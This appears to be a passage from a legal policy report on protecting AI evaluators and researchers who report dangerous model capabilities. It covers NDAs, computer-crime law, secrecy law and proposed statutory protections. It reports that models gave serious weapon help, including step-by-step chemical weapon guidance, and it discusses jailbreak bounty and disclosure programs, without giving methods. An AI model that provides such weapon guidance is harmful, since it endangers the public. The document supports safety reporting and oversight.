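Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to hide a crime from the authorities. When there is no crime, they tend to weigh the public's interest in disclosure against the company's interest in secrecy. An evaluator who reported, in confidence and without unnecessary detail, that an AI model gave serious help with a weapon would have a strong argument. But the evaluator would be making that argument after being sued, perhaps by one of the richest companies in the world. Most people would want to know whether they were protected before making a report.

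Existing bans on restrictive contracts are too narrow to cover reports of dangerous AI capabilities. Federal contractors may not use confidentiality agreements to stop employees or subcontractors from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators, but a dangerous capability is none of these. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede reports to the commission about possible violations of securities law. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, because a broad NDA can deter people from reporting even when no court would enforce it.

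Congress has widened whistleblower laws after courts and agencies read them narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress then extended the act to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that it also covers contractors' employees. A drafter who names evaluators at the start can avoid similar disputes over who is covered. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

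Even if an evaluator has signed an NDA, Commerce can demand its test results under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act if it can connect them to national defense. Section 707 helps protect the evaluator from liability for complying. Many NDAs also allow disclosures required by law, often after notice to the developer. But Commerce has to know whom to ask. It could send every evaluator of frontier models the same short survey each quarter, which would avoid singling anyone out. It would need approval for the form, and the Act would have to remain in force.

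Developers can fairly object that they may show an evaluator less if it can take what it learns to the government. The evaluator's right to report should therefore cover only what a capability report needs: the result, the method and the model's identity. A developer that refuses access because an evaluator might report a weapon risk would also find it hard to present the evaluation as independent.

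### Independent researchers and the law on testing

An independent researcher has usually agreed only to a website's terms of service, which often forbid the tests that reveal a dangerous capability. Longpre and Appel cite bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" as examples of terms that can deter research. The most likely penalty is the loss of an account, which also ends the research. A lawsuit for breach of contract is possible but less likely.

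The main criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a computer system does not violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Breaking a chatbot's terms of service is therefore unlikely to be a federal crime by itself. Getting into parts of a system that the company has closed off is much riskier.

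In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system safer. It does not cover someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort the owner.

The policy has four important limits for AI research:

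- It concerns a "security flaw or vulnerability". Getting past a model's safeguards may count, but a model's knowledge of virology is not obviously a flaw.
- It binds federal prosecutors only. State prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws.
- Companies can still sue under the act if they have suffered enough loss, usually at least $5,000 in a year.
- The department can withdraw it at any time, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court.

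Copyright law adds a smaller risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to cover testing generative AI. The Copyright Office advised against it, partly because the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not change. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027.

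A safe harbor offered by a developer addresses several of these problems. Longpre and Appel propose that companies publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke them. The company's permission also makes it much harder for anyone to argue that the access was unauthorized. But the promise covers only that company's systems. The company can change it later, at least for future tests, and it does not settle whether the researcher may report to the government.

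Bounty programs, which pay people for finding flaws, can complicate that last question. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. Both companies' programs on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required an NDA. Anthropic barred participants from disclosing even repaired flaws without its consent, and neither company clearly allowed participants to warn another developer whose model had the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that such terms can keep a finding from governments indefinitely.

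Researchers outside those programs may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the developer now called SpaceXAI with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a record could later help someone sue them for negligence.

Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, report it to other affected companies and publish it once Anthropic has agreed to the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend this approach to other dangers and to write exceptions for government reports into every NDA. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. This compromise would suit a coordinator, which needs to receive findings privately but doesn't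 need them published.

### When a model's answer may be secret

A researcher who asks a model about nuclear weapon design might receive an answer that is already secret under the Atomic Energy Act, because the government reads the Act as covering even data that private people produce. The courts have never fully settled whether that reading is constitutional. In 1979 the government won an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had written without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after other publications released similar material.

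The act's heaviest penalties apply to people who share such data intending to harm the United States or help another country, or with reason to believe it will be used that way. A confidential report to the right American official should not meet that test. Posting the answer online or sending it to a colleague abroad is far more dangerous. Current and former federal employees and contractors face an additional offense for knowingly giving restricted data to anyone not authorized to have it, so an evaluator who once held a government contract has particular reason to be careful.

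The Espionage Act covers information "relating to the national defense", which courts have generally limited to information the government keeps closely held. A model's summary of public papers may not qualify, but an answer that reproduced a leaked document might. Someone without authority to hold such information can break the law by passing it to a person not entitled to receive it, or by deliberately keeping it instead of handing it to an official who is. The safest course is therefore to report promptly to an office entitled to receive the information, which could exclude a developer's ordinary bug-report inbox.

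This is awkward for the researcher, because few people outside government know who may receive which information. The coordinator could publish a telephone number and short instructions telling researchers to describe the subject in general terms, not to send or copy the answer, and to wait for an official to arrange a secure transfer. The Attorney General could also extend the 2022 policy to people who follow those instructions. Neither step requires an act of Congress, but changing the offenses themselves does.

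Biological information has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so a model's dangerous answer about a virus is not automatically legally secret, although export rules may restrict who can see it.

### One evaluator under present law, an order and a statute

Suppose an evaluator at a nonprofit is testing an unreleased model under an NDA. The tests indicate the model gives a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. The developer replies that its safeguards will block such requests and that it still plans to release the model in three weeks. The evaluator doubts the safeguards and wants the government to check them.

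Under present law, the evaluator can safely tell the developer and, in most cases, the nonprofit. Telling anyone else is legally risky. The trade-secret immunity may not apply, because the evaluator suspects no violation, and California's clauses protect only the developer's own employees. If the nonprofit has a federal grant or contract, the contractor rule may stop it from dismissing the evaluator over a report to an inspector general. The rule would not stop the developer from suing the nonprofit or ending its access. A right to go to court after 210 days would also be of little help when the release is three weeks away.

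An executive order would give the evaluator someone to call and require the coordinator to alert the health department. The order could not cancel the evaluator's NDA, but the coordinator could invite the evaluator to say only that a Section 705 demand would be worthwhile. Even that hint might breach a strict NDA, so CAISI would do better to ask developers to accept a reporting exception in their testing agreements. Developers that want to keep good relations with the government would have a reason to agree.

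The President could also make such an exception a condition of federal contracts, along with a ban on retaliation. President Obama used this approach in 2014 to stop contractors from punishing employees who discussed their pay. These conditions would raise the same legal questions as the contractor reporting duty in clause 9, and a later president could undo them. The pay rule lost its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the older order that Obama had amended to create it.

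A statute could settle the matter before the evaluator made the call.

| Question | Present law | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | No office has this job | The coordinator | The coordinator, by law |
| Can the NDA prevent it? | Possibly; a court would decide | Possibly, unless the developer accepts an exception or Commerce demands the results | No |
| Can the developer sue? | Yes | Yes, with some protection for answering a valid demand | Not over a report that meets the conditions |
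| Can the nonprofit dismiss the evaluator? | Often, unless the contractor rule applies | Often, unless the contractor rule or a new contract condition applies | Not because of the report |
| Can the developer end the nonprofit's access? | Yes | Yes, unless it has agreed otherwise | Not because of the report |
| Must an agency respond? | No | Yes, while the order lasts | Yes |

The statute's advantage is largest for the people with the least bargaining power. A well-known evaluator can negotiate an exception to its NDA, as METR and Apollo negotiated their right to explain redactions, but a junior tester at a small subcontractor cannot.

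### Minimum protections

Congress could add the following clauses to any law that creates a coordinator. They are in plain language, and a legislative drafter would need to fit them to the rest of the bill.

1. **People.** The law protects current and former employees, contractors, anyone with access to a non-public model under a written agreement, and anyone who tests a public model in good faith.
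2. **Reports.** It protects a confidential report to the coordinator, a defender agency, an inspector general or Congress, if the person reasonably believes that a model has or may have a dual-use capability. The person does not have to show that anyone broke a law or responded badly. Classified material must go to someone cleared to receive it.
3. **Contracts.** No NDA, employment contract or terms of service may forbid or penalize a protected report. Developers must state this in the agreement itself.
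4. **Retaliation.** Neither an employer nor a developer may punish someone for a protected report, including by canceling equity, visa sponsorship, an account or a testing contract. A successful claimant can recover double back pay, with equity included.
5. **Lawsuits and prosecution.** Nobody is liable under contract, trade-secret, computer-misuse or copyright law for making a protected report. A researcher is also not liable for the testing behind it, if the researcher followed published safety rules, avoided other people's data and did no more than necessary to establish the result.
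6. **Secret material.** Someone who unexpectedly receives an answer that may be secret does not commit an offense by holding it briefly, if they tell the coordinator promptly, secure it and follow instructions.
7. **Identity.** The coordinator may not reveal who made a report without that person's consent, unless a court orders it or an imminent danger requires it.
8. **Conditions.** The protections do not cover a person who knows the report is false or recklessly disregards whether it is true. They also do not cover anyone who sells or publishes the dangerous material, or who takes far more confidential information than the report needs.

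Clause 8 is there because a bad report could do real damage. A rival's tip apparently led to the Fable 5 restriction, and an evaluator with a grudge could try to cause another. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie deliberately to an agency about something important. The recklessness condition goes further and would remove protection from someone who reported that a model could design a virus but had neither looked at the model's answers nor asked anyone able to judge them.

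Congress should protect people even when their reports contain ordinary mistakes. Tests for dangerous capabilities often give wrong results, and testers who might have to prove in court that every step was careful would be tempted to delay reporting until they were certain. Protection also should not depend on motive, because an employee who resents a manager may still be right about the model, and the coordinator can check by having CAISI repeat the test. The developer should get an early chance to respond to the report without learning who sent it. The coordinator should not recommend restrictions based on an unverified report except in an emergency.

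Clause 7 has a practical weakness because a developer can probably guess who made a report if only four people tested the model. The ban on retaliation therefore has to protect the whole team and its employer, so that a developer cannot avoid the law by punishing everyone.
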